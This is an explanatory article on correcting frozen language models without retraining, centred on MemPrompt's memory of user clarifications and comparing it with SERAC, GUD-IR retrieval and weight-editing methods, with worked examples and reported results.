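# Editing a frozen language model through its prompt with a memory of user corrections

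## What does it mean to edit a model through its input?

Developers can correct a deployed language model without retraining it. They store each user's correction as text, retrieve it when a similar request arrives, and add it to the model's input. An early system that does this, MemPrompt (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022), ran on GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2020. In one example from the paper, a user asks "What word is similar to good?" and GPT-3 answers with a rhyme, "wood". The user explains that "similar to" means "with similar meaning", and the system stores the explanation in a memory. When the user later asks for a word similar to "surprised", the system retrieves the explanation and adds it to the question, and GPT-3 answers "amazed".

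GPT-3's weights did not change between the two questions. The user could correct GPT-3 without knowing a synonym for "good", because they only had to notice that it had misread the question. A clarification is a correction that explains what the user meant without giving the answer.

Training sets a model's weights, which are the numbers, often billions of them, that turn an input into an output. A frozen model's weights stay fixed while people use it. The prompt is the text the model receives, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once. A few-shot prompt puts some worked examples, each an input with its output, before the new question, and the model continues the pattern. MemPrompt relies on this by including clarifications in some of its examples, which shows GPT-3 how to respond to them.

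To find an old correction for a new question, a program has to compare texts by meaning. The usual method turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists, treated as vectors u and v, by computing u·v / (|u||v|). The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

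### Changing the weights or changing the prompt

Write f_θ(x) for the output that a model with weights θ gives for an input x. A developer who wants a different output can change θ or change x, a choice that *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) builds into its definition of editing. Weight editing changes θ:

f_θ(x) → f_θ′(x)

Extrinsic editing keeps θ and changes what the model reads:

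f_θ(x) → f_θ(C(x, M(x)))

Here M(x) is what the retriever finds when it looks up x in a correction memory, which stores past requests, each paired with the correction it received. C builds the prompt from the new request and any entries the retriever returns. It also contains a gate, a rule that discards entries too different from the request to be useful.

The formulas already show where side effects can arise. If the gate lets nothing through, C returns the ordinary prompt and the frozen model computes what it always computed. Weight editing offers no such guarantee, since every input now passes through θ′. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay*, write its aim as a minimisation:

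θ′ = argmin [ Σ L₁(f(q_i), y_i) + λ Σ L₂(f(q_j), y_j) ]

The L₁ terms push the model towards the new answers y_i. The L₂ terms push it to keep its old answers on a sample of other inputs, typically drawn from a source such as Wikipedia, but they don't directly protect its answers on inputs outside that sample. λ sets the balance between the L₁ and L₂ terms.

Researchers disagree about how much harm this does in practice. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, concluded that the editing methods of the time updated facts with minimal disruption to a model's general abilities. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, found that the weight-editing methods they tested consistently damaged core abilities. A simple baseline that retrieved the new knowledge beat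 all of those methods in every condition. Ren and colleagues argue that earlier evaluations did too little to test reasoning and long sequences of edits.

Ren and colleagues base their explanation on directions in a model's internal representations along which the signal is normally very faint. Suppose an edit shifts the representation by an amount c along a direction whose singular value, a measure of signal strength over n inputs, is σ. Relative to the usual signal, the shift has size √n·|c|/σ, which grows without limit as σ shrinks. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model that Meta released in 2024, the largest singular value was about 4,922 and the smallest 0.0000385, so even a tiny shift could far exceed the usual signal in the faintest direction. Ren and colleagues do not assume that such directions carry anything meaningful, so the measured damage is better evidence against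 weight editing than the geometry is.

### Which answers ought to change

Correcting one answer usually means that others should change too. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) defines an edit's scope as the set of inputs whose correct answer the edit affects. Its example, now out of date, is the edit "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson". Some questions are clearly in scope, some are only just in scope, and some seem to be in scope but are not.

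| Question | Place relative to the edit scope | Answer wanted after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the prime minister of the UK? | easy in-scope | Boris Johnson |
| Where is Boris Johnson the PM? | hard in-scope | the UK |
| Where did Boris Johnson go to university? | hard out-of-scope | whatever the model answered before |

A system that only repeats the stored answer gets the hard in-scope question wrong. A system that matches on resemblance may wrongly apply the edit to the hard out-of-scope question, which shares a name with the edit but isn't about who holds the office.

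Three tests measure how well an edit works. Reliability is the share of edits for which the model gives the new answer to the question the edit targets. Generality is the share of rephrased questions that also get the new answer. Specificity is the share of unrelated questions on which the edited model f′ and the original model f agree, or the average of 1[f′(x) = f(x)] over inputs x outside the edit's scope. Specificity compares the edited model's output with the original output, even if the original was wrong, so leaving an unrelated mistake unchanged does not lower the score.

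Reliability is also called accuracy or edit success, and specificity is also called locality or retention. Papers differ more substantively in how they score hard in-scope questions. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, count answers that follow logically from the edit as part of generality. Ren and colleagues restrict generality to paraphrases and score logical consequences separately, as portability. Generality scores from two papers are comparable only if both papers define generality the same way.

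The scope of a clarification is harder to define than that of a fact. The remark that "similar to" means "with similar meaning" should apply to many later questions about words. But Madaan and colleagues also discuss the question "What sounds similar to sighted?", which contains "similar to" but falls outside the scope because the user does want a homophone. No list of facts can settle such cases, so the gate has to classify them from the wording.

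### Neighbouring methods and their names

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples without restricting how the weights change. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* that this takes a lot of computation and can make the model lose knowledge it already had. Weight editing is more selective. Some methods find the layers that seem to hold a fact and change those, while others train a separate network to predict the change to the weights. Fine-tuning and weight editing both need access to the weights, which an extrinsic edit does not.

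Surveys classify the field differently and disagree on where MemPrompt belongs. Wang and colleagues' 2023 survey lists it as a model editing method. *Bring Your Own Knowledge* (Wang, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) reserves "model editing" for changes to parameters and places MemPrompt under retrieval. More recent papers, including *ManiEdit* (2026) and *DynEdit* (2026), tend to divide the field in two, although they do so in different ways.

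| Source | Groups of methods | Group that covers corrections kept as text |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | external memorisation; global optimisation; local modification | external memorisation |
| Zhang and colleagues | resorting to external knowledge; merging knowledge into the model; editing intrinsic knowledge | resorting to external knowledge |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | continual learning; model editing; retrieval | retrieval |
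| Ren and colleagues | locate-then-edit; meta-learning; additional parameters; external memory | external memory |
| *ManiEdit* | memory-based, with explicit or parametric memory; model editing | explicit memory |
| *DynEdit* | context augmentation; parameter modification | context augmentation |

Some "memory-based" methods leave the original weights untouched but do not work through the prompt. GRACE keeps a codebook of values that it swaps in for the model's hidden states, the numbers that pass between its layers. SERAC, the system of Mitchell and colleagues, stores edits as text but sends the questions they cover to a second, smaller model. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025) groups both with techniques that supply new information in the context, even though a customer who can only send prompts to a model could not use GRACE.

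Editing a model through its input is most similar to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and puts them into the prompt. In-context knowledge editing works in much the same way, overriding a learned fact by stating the new one in the prompt, often with examples. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) describes the two as closely related. Liu and colleagues go further and classify editing methods that query an external knowledge base as RAG rather than genuine parameter editing. *Knowledge Editing through Chain-of-Thought* (2024) treats in-context editing as a possible variant of RAG, but one specialised for small, precise updates, which ordinary RAG handled less well in the paper's comparisons.

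By contrast, Wang and colleagues argue in their 2023 survey that RAG is unsuitable for editing because it leaves the model's inherent knowledge unchanged. The same reasoning would exclude MemPrompt, which also leaves that knowledge unchanged, yet they count MemPrompt as editing.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues offer a better reason, arguing that RAG supplements what a model knows, whereas an edit has to overwrite one fact and leave neighbouring facts unchanged. They tested this by applying a retriever trained for RAG to CounterFact, a benchmark of deliberately false facts, with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from 2024. The edit succeeded in 83% of cases, but only 8% of the neighbouring facts stayed unchanged. With their own retriever, the figures were 96% and 60%. However, the RAG retriever was trained for open-domain question answering, and they did not adapt it. The experiment therefore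 shows that a retriever's training goal matters, but not that RAG and editing are fundamentally different.

The dispute is partly about labels, since both use the same mechanism. The more useful differences are in what the store contains and how it grows. Madaan and colleagues accept that their system resembles retrieval-augmented question answering, but point out that it searches a changing memory of user feedback, while earlier systems searched a text corpus or past question-answer pairs. An encyclopaedia won't contain the fact that a particular user wants a synonym when asking for something "similar to" a word.

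### What the edit leaves in place

A stored correction is appealing largely because it is text. An administrator can read the entry to see why an answer changed, or delete it to restore the earlier behaviour. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) describes external storage as more traceable, but with routing overhead that grows with the number of edits.

Corrections stored as text can also be reused with another model, and so can some of the components that apply them. Mitchell and colleagues designed their trained editor to work with several base models without modification. But a correction may be unnecessary for the new model. MemPrompt relies on a fixed model making similar errors on similar inputs. If a newer model never confuses synonyms with homophones, an old entry correcting that error only takes up room in the context window.

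The old behaviour remains in the weights, so if the retriever misses the entry, GPT-3 is as likely as ever to answer "wood". Paraphrasing the question can cause a miss, which *ManiEdit* lists among the weaknesses of methods that depend on retrieval. Even when the right entry reaches the prompt, the model may not follow it. *Knowledge Editing through Chain-of-Thought* describes cases in which a model was shown an edited fact and used its reasoning to "rectify" it.

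Zhang and colleagues count permanence as an advantage of weight editing, because anyone who obtains the weights also gets the edit. This matters most when the aim is to erase information. A prompt instruction can stop a model from giving out a private address, but the address is still in θ for anyone who runs the model without that instruction.

The idea of leaving a faulty rule in place and keeping its exceptions beside it is much older than GPT-3. In *Language and Memory*, Schank (1980) proposed memory structures that organise past experiences and help a reader understand new ones. In a later book chapter, *Failure-driven Memory*, Schank (1999) argued that the ability to learn depends on the ability to find the stored experience most like the present one. MemPrompt gives its retriever roughly this task. Madaan and colleagues also cite the psychologists Jacoby and Wahlheim, whose theory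 of recursive reminding suggests that people index a corrected error by the context in which they made it.

MemPrompt's closest predecessor is ALFRED, a program that dealt with everyday knowledge of political economics and is described in *Failure-Driven Reminding for Incremental Learning* (Riesbeck, 1981). When one of its rules for understanding a story failed, ALFRED attached the failure and its correction to that rule but otherwise left the rule alone. The next time the rule failed, ALFRED retrieved the stored episode. MemPrompt looks for corrections earlier, before the model answers and possibly errs again. In Riesbeck's account, the program later modified the rule itself, once it could sort the exceptions into classes. MemPrompt has no such stage, so GPT-3's weights stay the same as the table of corrections grows.

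## How does MemPrompt store and reuse a correction?

Each row in MemPrompt's memory table comes from a request that GPT-3 misread. *Memory-assisted prompt editing to improve GPT-3 after deployment* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) describes each exchange with four symbols. The user's request is x and GPT-3's answer is y. Along with y, GPT-3 outputs u, a statement of how it understood the request. If u is wrong, the user can reply with feedback, fb.

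GPT-3 writes its interpretation of the question, u, and its answer, y, as a single sentence. In "the synonym for surrogate is substitute", u is everything up to "is", and y is "substitute". If GPT-3 gave only the last word, the user would have to infer from it how GPT-3 had interpreted the question.

In the correction memory M, x is the key and fb is the value. The retriever Ω compares a new request with the keys, a combiner, C, adds any feedback it finds to the request, and a prompter, P, places the result after a fixed set of examples, p. GPT-3 therefore receives

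P(p, C(x, Ω(x, M)))

and continues the text. Madaan and colleagues describe C as the gate, but in the version they built, C only joins the two texts. The filtering happens in the retriever, which normally accepts a match on the word tasks only if the cosine similarity between the new request and a stored key reaches 0.9. They left a more principled gate for later work.

MemPrompt adds an entry to its memory table only when a user notices that the model has misread a request and comments on it, so the table grows with the number of reported misreadings, which may be far smaller than the number of requests.

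### Examples with and without feedback

The fixed examples come in two forms. Plain examples, written x → u, y, go straight from a question to an understanding and an answer. Clarified examples, written (x, fb) → u, y, also have feedback in the input. These four come from the prompt for word questions:

| Form | Feedback fb | Question x | Output u and y |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain | none | What is the synonym for < surrogate >? | the synonym for surrogate is substitute |
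| plain | none | What is the antonym for < prohibition >? | the antonym for prohibition is permit |
| clarified | when I ask for like, I want a synonym | what is like < provident >? | the synonym for provident is prudent |
| clarified | when I ask for opposite, I want an antonym | What is the opposite of < citation >? | the antonym for citation is award |

In the prompt, a vertical bar and the word "clarification" separate the question from the feedback. A hash sign separates the input from the output, and the word END closes each example. The full prompt has ten examples, five of each form. Each form covers all five word tasks once: synonyms, antonyms, homophones, definitions and example sentences.

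The plain examples show GPT-3 that it should state how it understands a request before answering. The clarified examples also show it how to use feedback, because the feedback in each one determines how the output begins. For example, after "when I ask for like, I want a synonym", the output starts with "the synonym for". The plain examples are still needed because GPT-3 receives no feedback when a request has no match in memory.

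The content of the feedback depends on the task. In word-scrambling puzzles, the feedback specifies which rearrangement the user has in mind. Madaan and colleagues also asked GPT-3 to judge everyday situations as good, bad or okay, and there u names the moral issue. The clarified examples for these judgements contain the same sentence twice, first as feedback and then as u. In one, a cat has fallen asleep on somebody who wants to get up. The feedback describes the question as being about "waking up an animal because you would like to move", u repeats this, and the judgement is "It's okay". The repetition shows GPT-3 that it should adopt the user's description of the situation before judging it.

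### One correction from start to finish

Suppose the memory is empty and a user asks "what is akin to fast?", an example that Madaan and colleagues use. The retriever finds nothing, so the prompt ends with the bare question. GPT-3 continues with "The opposite of fast is" and an answer such as "slow". The user can tell from the first few words that GPT-3 has misread "akin to", and replies "i wanted a synonym". The memory now has one row:

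| Key (x) | Value (fb) |
|---|---|
| what is akin to fast? | i wanted a synonym |

Later the same user, or a different one, asks "what is akin to pretty?". If the two questions are similar enough, the retriever returns the stored feedback and the combiner attaches it. With the separators left out, GPT-3 receives this prompt:

```
[five plain examples]
[five clarified examples]
what is akin to < pretty > ? | clarification: i wanted a synonym
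```

If GPT-3 follows the pattern of the clarified examples, its output will begin "the synonym for pretty is". The feedback works for "pretty" because it does not mention "fast". The table still has one row, since the user had nothing to correct after the second question.

A log that Madaan and colleagues published with their code records a case from November 2021. The seventh question was "what has a < sonny > like ring to it?", and the memory held one entry. Its key was "what has a like ring to it", because the system had removed the word the earlier user was asking about. The system also removed "sonny" from the new question, which then matched the key exactly. The stored feedback was that the user wanted a homonym, Madaan and colleagues' early term for a homophone, so GPT-3 began its answer with "the homonym for sonny is".

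Removing the target word lets one correction apply to every question with the same phrasing. The angle brackets make this easy because they mark the word to remove. Ordinary requests have no such markers, so a retriever has to identify which words matter.

### Correcting a reading without knowing the answer

Madaan and colleagues designed u for users who can't supply the right output. They mention translation as an example. Someone who needs a translation often can't produce or check one, but could still see from u that GPT-3 was about to summarise the text instead of translating it.

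The experiments used a program in place of human users, so they did not test this on people. The program compared u with the intended reading and supplied feedback from a template when the two differed. Better evidence comes from text-to-SQL systems, which turn a question into a query in SQL, a standard database language. In *Speak to your Parser*, Elgohary, Hosseini and Awadallah (2020) hired ten crowd workers who knew no SQL. The workers saw a question, a plain-language explanation of the query a system had produced, and a few rows of each database table. They recognised correct queries as correct 96.4% of the time. In a sample of 200 of their corrections, 81.5% fully described how to repair the query. These workers were probably more careful than typical users, since the researchers selected them for past performance and dropped those who gave inaccurate feedback.

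Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations*, let users edit the explanation directly. In a study, 24 participants completed almost twice as many tasks correctly as with a system based on drop-down menus, in the same amount of time, and almost four times as many as with a system that asked yes-or-no questions.

Both studies suggest that people can correct an interpretation even when they could not write the output themselves. However, both systems used fixed rules to build their explanations from the SQL query, so the explanation described the query that the database would run. GPT-3 generates u as it does any other text, and no rule ensures that u reflects the process that produces y.

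People also give incomplete corrections. *LiveAsset* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 331 messages in which programmers corrected or clarified something for a coding assistant. In 135 of them (41%), the programmer pointed out a problem without saying what the result should be. MemPrompt's simulated user always gives a complete clarification. If a real user wrote only "that's wrong", MemPrompt could store and retrieve the remark, but it wouldn't help GPT-3 with the next request. LiveAsset handles such complaints by comparing the assistant's work before and after the correction. MemPrompt's table doesn't include that comparison, since it stores only the request and the feedback.

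### When the understanding and the answer disagree

GPT-3 writes its understanding, u, before its answer, y, so u is already in the text when GPT-3 produces y. This makes the two likely to agree but does not guarantee it, and Madaan and colleagues' sample outputs include mismatches in both directions.

One question, "< leper > means what?", asks for a definition. Without any memory, GPT-3 misread the question and began its answer with "a sentence with leper is". It then described a person with the disease, which worked well enough as a definition. When asked "What is like < pneumatic >?", GPT-3 said it was giving a homophone but answered "hydraulic", which is related to "pneumatic" in meaning, not in sound.

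The reverse happened when a question asked for something that sounds like "seeder". MemPrompt used its memory to correctly identify the request as one for a homophone, but then gave the wrong answer, "said". In the logged case about "sonny", it answered "stunny", which is not a word.

In the "leper" case, a user who checks u will complain about an output that was already usable, and the memory will store the complaint. In the "seeder" case, u is right, so the user has nothing in it to criticise. A user who doesn't know a homophone for "seeder" may accept "said", and the error will never be recorded. Feedback on u can therefore repair a misreading, but it can't supply knowledge or skill that GPT-3 lacks.

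On the word tasks, Madaan and colleagues scored u, not y, which is why the log marks "stunny" as correct. They report a near-perfect correlation between the two, so mismatches may be rare. Scoring y would also have had problems, because some reference answers were wrong. For example, the dataset lists "made" as the homophone of "mane", while MemPrompt gave "main".

More recent work has measured how far a model's account of itself matches its behaviour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models make decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted what each model would decide in a slightly different case, with and without its explanation. The measure was

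NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

which is the net share of prediction errors that the explanations removed. It ranged from 11% to 37%. But 5% to 15% of explanations misled all five of the predicting models. The worst rate came from a very small model, and the larger ones, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, were mostly between 6% and 8%. These explanations concern decisions, whereas u concerns what a request means, so the percentages don't transfer directly to MemPrompt. They do suggest that a self-description is useful evidence about a model and is sometimes badly wrong.

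A model may also register what a user wants without acting on it. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) studied messages in which people shared something they had made, hoping for either recognition or criticism. A simple classifier reading the internal activations of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, could tell the two apart perfectly. Yet when the sender wanted recognition, the model gave it without unrequested feedback only 65% of the time. Three of the six models in the main comparison showed this gap, and all three had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Since u is an output, it may be wrong even when the model has registered the user's intention.

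### Do similar requests deserve the same feedback?

MemPrompt can reuse feedback only if similar requests call for similar feedback. Madaan and colleagues write this assumption as

x_i ∼ x_j ⇔ fb_i ∼ fb_j

where ∼ means "is similar to". Read from left to right, the formula justifies applying old feedback to a new request that resembles an old one. Read from right to left, it implies that requests needing the same feedback will resemble each other, which is what allows the retriever to find them.

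Case-based reasoning, a much older AI method, relies on the same assumption when it uses the solution to one problem to guide the solution to another. *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (2026) lists its four usual steps: retrieve similar cases, reuse their solutions, revise them to fit, and retain the new experience. MemPrompt skips the revising step, copying fb into the new prompt word for word and leaving GPT-3 to adapt it.

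MemPrompt can retrieve the wrong correction when two requests look alike but need different feedback. Madaan and colleagues' questions include "What is like…?", which asks for a synonym, and "What is unlike…?", which asks for an antonym. One of MemPrompt's retrievers compares texts by Levenshtein distance, the minimum number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into the other. "What is like" is 2 edits from "what is unlike" but 6 from "what is akin to", another way of asking for a synonym. If the memory holds a correction for "what is like", this retriever will therefore rate it a better match for the antonym question than for the other synonym question.

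The harm this does depends partly on how the user phrased the feedback. "When I ask for like, I want a synonym" includes a condition for when it applies, so GPT-3 has some chance of ignoring it if the question contains "unlike". "I wanted a synonym" has no such condition, and it could easily cause GPT-3 to miss a question it would have answered correctly.

Identical requests can need different feedback. Madaan and colleagues note that someone who asks for a word similar to "ring" may want one with a similar meaning or a similar sound. If two users type the same question with different intentions, the similarity between their questions is 1, so no threshold can separate them. The table doesn't record who gave the feedback, so one user's correction also applies to the other.

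Ethical situations that call for the same feedback can be worded very differently. One says that Tom hated skating because he had no sense of balance, and its feedback explains that the question is about practising more to improve your skills. The same feedback suits another situation, in which Jordyn was trying to improve her soccer skills, but the two descriptions have almost no words in common. Madaan and colleagues warn that the retriever may miss the stored feedback or return something misleading. To address this, they trained a second model to draft feedback for the new situation, then searched for the stored feedback closest to the draft.

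A missed match costs less than a false one, which gives GPT-3 an instruction that the user never gave for that request.

### Storing answers instead of clarifications

Some questions are hard to misread, so if GPT-3 names the wrong official language for a country, it probably understood the question but got the fact wrong. For such cases, Madaan and colleagues tried a version of MemPrompt without u on WebQA, a set of factual questions about people, places and events. The user in this version is an expert who supplies the correct answer a when GPT-3 gets a question wrong. The system stores the pair (q, a) only in those cases.

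The stored pairs then serve as few-shot examples. Each prompt contains 16 question-answer pairs. Eight are always the same, and the other eight are the most similar questions that the model previously got wrong, with their correct answers. Earlier experiments with GPT-3 had used 64 examples, but Madaan and colleagues used 16 to save money.

The retrieved examples became more relevant as the memory filled. After 1% of the questions, the system retrieved "what did st augustine do?" for a question about Harper Lee's high school, because the memory held nothing closer. After 90%, it retrieved questions about where Otto Frank and Derek Fisher went to college for the same question about Scott Fitzgerald. Accuracy also rose over the run.

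Knowing where Otto Frank studied doesn't tell GPT-3 where Fitzgerald did, so the stored answer can't simply replace the wrong one. Madaan and colleagues attribute the improvement to GPT-3 seeing examples of the kind it had previously got wrong. The examples may also show what sort of answer WebQA expects, such as the name of a university rather than a city. Either way, this version uses similarity to find an example of the same type, usually the answer to another question, rather than a clarification that should apply to the new request as it stands.

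That difference creates a risk when two questions are very similar. Near the end of the run, the question "what team did david beckham play for before la galaxy?" retrieved another about Beckham's team in 2012. The answer to the 2012 question is wrong for the new one, so GPT-3 has to imitate the example without copying its answer.

### Requests in Hindi and Punjabi

Madaan and colleagues also tested MemPrompt on users who don't write fluent English. They wrote the word questions in Hindi and Punjabi, using the Latin alphabet and keeping the target word in English. For example, "< foot > ka vilom kya hai?" asks in Hindi for the opposite of "foot". GPT-3 misunderstood such questions. The feedback explained in English what the user wanted, so each correction in effect taught the system one of the user's own phrases. This simple form of personalisation doesn't need a translation system or further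 training of GPT-3.

For these questions, Madaan and colleagues assumed that no trained retriever was available and used Levenshtein distance to find the closest stored question. They report large gains over GPT-3 without a memory. The method relies on users repeating a phrase in nearly the same form, because differently worded questions can have the same meaning but very different spellings. In the Punjabi set, for example, "de ult ki hunda ae" and "ton bhin ki ae" both ask for an antonym, while "jidan ki hunda ae" asks for a synonym. With the target words removed, "de ult ki hunda ae" is 6 edits from the synonym question but at least 11 from the other antonym question.

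## How is the right correction found?

MemPrompt's standard retriever finds the stored request most similar to the new one and returns the feedback stored with it if their cosine similarity is at least 0.9. This usually works for questions about words, because questions that need the same clarification tend to be worded almost identically apart from the target word.

Ethical situations are harder to match. Madaan and colleagues give the examples of someone who submits a false time sheet and someone at a party who tells their parents they are studying. Both involve lying to someone in authority, so a correction that names this principle for one should help with the other. But the descriptions share few words and little subject matter. A general-purpose embedding model is likely to place the time sheet near other sentences about work, including ones that involve no lying. Lowering the similarity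 threshold wouldn't fix this, because a harmless question about time sheets would probably still match the time sheet example more closely than the party example would.

### Learning which situations share a correction

Madaan and colleagues first tried to train a better embedding function, f. They took pairs of situations, x_i and x_j, whose feedback they already had, and minimised

(cos(f(x_i), f(x_j)) − cos(fb_i, fb_j))²

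The first cosine measures how close f places the two situations. The second is the target, and measures how similar their feedback is. Suppose f gives the time sheet and the party a similarity of 0.2, but their feedback is identical (a similarity of 1). The loss is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, and training adjusts f to bring the situations together. If two situations about time sheets have a similarity of 0.9 but their feedback has a similarity of only 0.1, the loss is again 0.64, and training moves them apart. With a well-trained f, the retriever could find situations that need the same feedback as a new one, even though the new one has no feedback yet.

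In practice the training was unstable. Madaan and colleagues attribute this to the fact that extremely different situations can have identical feedback. To place such situations together, f has to learn connections that aren't apparent from the wording, and they had limited training data. Specific feedback makes this harder because fewer situations share it.

The second retriever, GUD-IR, replaces the vector with text. It searches the memory with a draft of the feedback written by T5, a sequence-to-sequence model, which turns one text into another. The draft can be rough because it is only a search query. For the party, T5 might write "lying to your parents", which is much closer to "lying to authority" than the original description is. A developer can also read the draft, so if the system retrieves the wrong feedback, they can tell whether the error came from the draft or the search.

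On the ethical situations with free-text feedback, GPT-3 scored 34.4 without a memory. MemPrompt scored 38.5 with a retriever based on sentence embeddings and 45.2 with GUD-IR. The memory therefore added 4.1 points with the first retriever, and switching to GUD-IR added another 6.7.

GUD-IR needs training data that a developer starting with an empty memory wouldn't have. Madaan and colleagues trained T5 on situations from an existing ethics dataset, each paired with a "rule of thumb" that served as its feedback. They also suggest searching the training set for feedback, which would give the retriever far more to choose from than a few early users could provide.

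Retrieval remained a common source of error. Madaan and colleagues sampled ethical situations for which the system had stated the wrong understanding, and attributed 18% of the errors to irrelevant feedback from memory. In one situation, somebody looked at an ex-girlfriend's Instagram account and felt pleased that she was less pretty than before. The retrieved feedback was about looking at someone's social media, but the reference answer concerned judging people by their appearance. In another 50% of the errors, an unimportant detail had distracted the model, and bad retrieval accounted for 30% of these cases. In total, retrieval was responsible for about a third of the sampled errors.

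### Separating the decision from the answer

GUD-IR looks for the closest correction, which may still be the wrong one to apply. SERAC, the system that Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a component specifically to judge whether a stored edit applies. It surrounds a frozen base model with three parts:

- The edit memory stores each edit as text. An edit can be a question with its new answer, or an instruction such as "Topic: bananas. Sentiment: negative".
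- The scope classifier, g, takes a stored edit z and a new input x and estimates the probability that x is within the edit's scope.
- The counterfactual model, h, is a smaller language model that takes z and x together and produces the answer that would be correct if z were true.

SERAC scores the new input against every stored edit and keeps only the edit z* with the highest score, β. It then follows this rule:

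- if β < 0.5, return the base model's answer, f_base(x)
- if β ≥ 0.5, return the counterfactual model's answer, h(z*, x)

SERAC uses one edit at a time, which prevents edits from interfering with each other in the same answer, but also prevents SERAC from combining two edits.

The example below applies the rule to three edits from an illustration by Mitchell and colleagues: hydrogen cyanide (HCN) is poisonous, Boris Johnson is the UK prime minister, and Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain. The last two are long out of date, and the scores are invented.

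| New question | HCN edit | Johnson edit | Messi edit | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Messi at Barça? | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.94 | counterfactual model, with the Messi edit |
| Why is the sky blue? | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | base model |
| Where is Boris Johnson the PM? | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.02 | base model (a miss) |
| Where did Boris Johnson go to university? | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.02 | counterfactual model (a false match) |

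For the first question, the counterfactual model receives the Messi edit along with the question and should answer "No", a word that doesn't appear in the edit. The last two rows show the errors a classifier can make when a question is near the edge of an edit's scope.

Mitchell and colleagues trained the classifier and the counterfactual model separately. For each training edit z, they had inputs inside its scope, x_in, with their correct answers, y_in, and inputs outside it, x_out. The classifier minimises the average of

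−[log g(z, x_in) + log(1 − g(z, x_out))]

A score of 0.58 for the question about Johnson's university adds −log(0.42), or about 0.87, to this loss. A score of 0.02 would add only 0.02, so training pushes the score down. The counterfactual model minimises the average of

−log p(y_in | z, x_in)

It trains only on inputs that the edit affects, so it never learns when to ignore an edit and depends on the classifier to make that decision.

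Mitchell and colleagues built their training data from paraphrases, which they could produce by translating a question into another language and back, and from automatically generated questions about logical consequences. For a harder test set, they chose out-of-scope questions whose embeddings were close to the edit's. These are the questions a simple similarity search is most likely to get wrong.

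### Why finding the edit was not enough

Mitchell and colleagues tested SERAC on four tasks, mostly with ten edits in memory. QA uses factual questions and their paraphrases. QA-hard adds logical consequences and closely related questions that the edit should not affect. In the fact-checking task, each edit is a piece of evidence, and the model has to judge claims in light of it. The dialogue task uses instructions to change a chatbot's opinion of a topic. Edit success measures how well the system does on in-scope inputs, and is simply the share of correct answers on the first three tasks:

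| Task | Base model | SERAC | Retrieve-and-prompt | Lookup | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA | T5-large | 0.986 | 0.487 | 0.944 | 0.823 |
| QA-hard | T5-large | 0.913 | 0.278 | 0.515 | 0.478 |
| Fact-checking | BERT-base | 0.877 | 0.627 | 0.565 | 0.598 |
| Dialogue | BlenderBot-90M | 0.991 | 0.506 | not applicable | 0.494 |

Lookup returns a stored answer word for word if the new question is close enough to an old one. Lookup did well on paraphrases but poorly on QA-hard, where the right answer to the new question often differs from the stored one.

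Retrieve-and-prompt is the version closest to MemPrompt. It used the same classifier as SERAC to find the edit, but gave the edit to the base model instead of the counterfactual model. Its edit success was about half of SERAC's on QA and less than a third on QA-hard. Since both used the same classifier, the difference must come from how the base model used the edit.

This is weak evidence against correcting larger models through their prompts. T5-large has 770 million parameters, and Mitchell and colleagues used a version trained to answer questions without supporting text. The counterfactual model on these tasks, T5-small, was much smaller, but it had been trained to use edits. MemPrompt gives GPT-3 some of the same preparation by including clarified examples in the prompt. Still, the result shows that a system can retrieve the right correction and give the wrong answer, so developers need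 to measure retrieval separately from whether the model uses what was retrieved.

SERAC also left most unrelated answers unchanged. Its drawdown, the share of out-of-scope answers that change after an edit, was 0.9% on QA, 2.8% on QA-hard and 5.1% on fact-checking, compared with 18.7%, 25.5% and 2.1% for MEND. With 75 edits, SERAC's performance on QA hardly changed, while MEND failed almost completely. Because SERAC needs no access to the base model's weights, Mitchell and colleagues could also use the same trained editor with T5 models of different sizes, and the results were nearly identical.

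### Judging scope and applying the edit

Since SERAC's classifier and counterfactual model are separate, Mitchell and colleagues could measure the accuracy of each. On QA-hard they found:

| Type of question | Classifier accuracy | Counterfactual model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| easy in-scope | 98.5% | 99.6% |
| hard in-scope | 85.5% | 98.7% |
| easy out-of-scope | 99.6% | 12.3% |
| hard out-of-scope | 96.7% | 4.2% |

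On hard in-scope questions, the classifier missed the edit 14.5% of the time, while the counterfactual model got only 1.3% of answers wrong. Working out what followed from an edit was therefore much easier than recognising that the edit was relevant. The bottom two rows show that if the classifier lets an unrelated question through, the counterfactual model almost always gets it wrong.

The results on fact-checking were less clear. The classifier wrongly accepted 29.4% of hard out-of-scope claims, which was the largest source of error. On in-scope claims, however, the classifier was 90.9% accurate and the counterfactual model 87.5%, so using the evidence was at least as hard as recognising that it was relevant.

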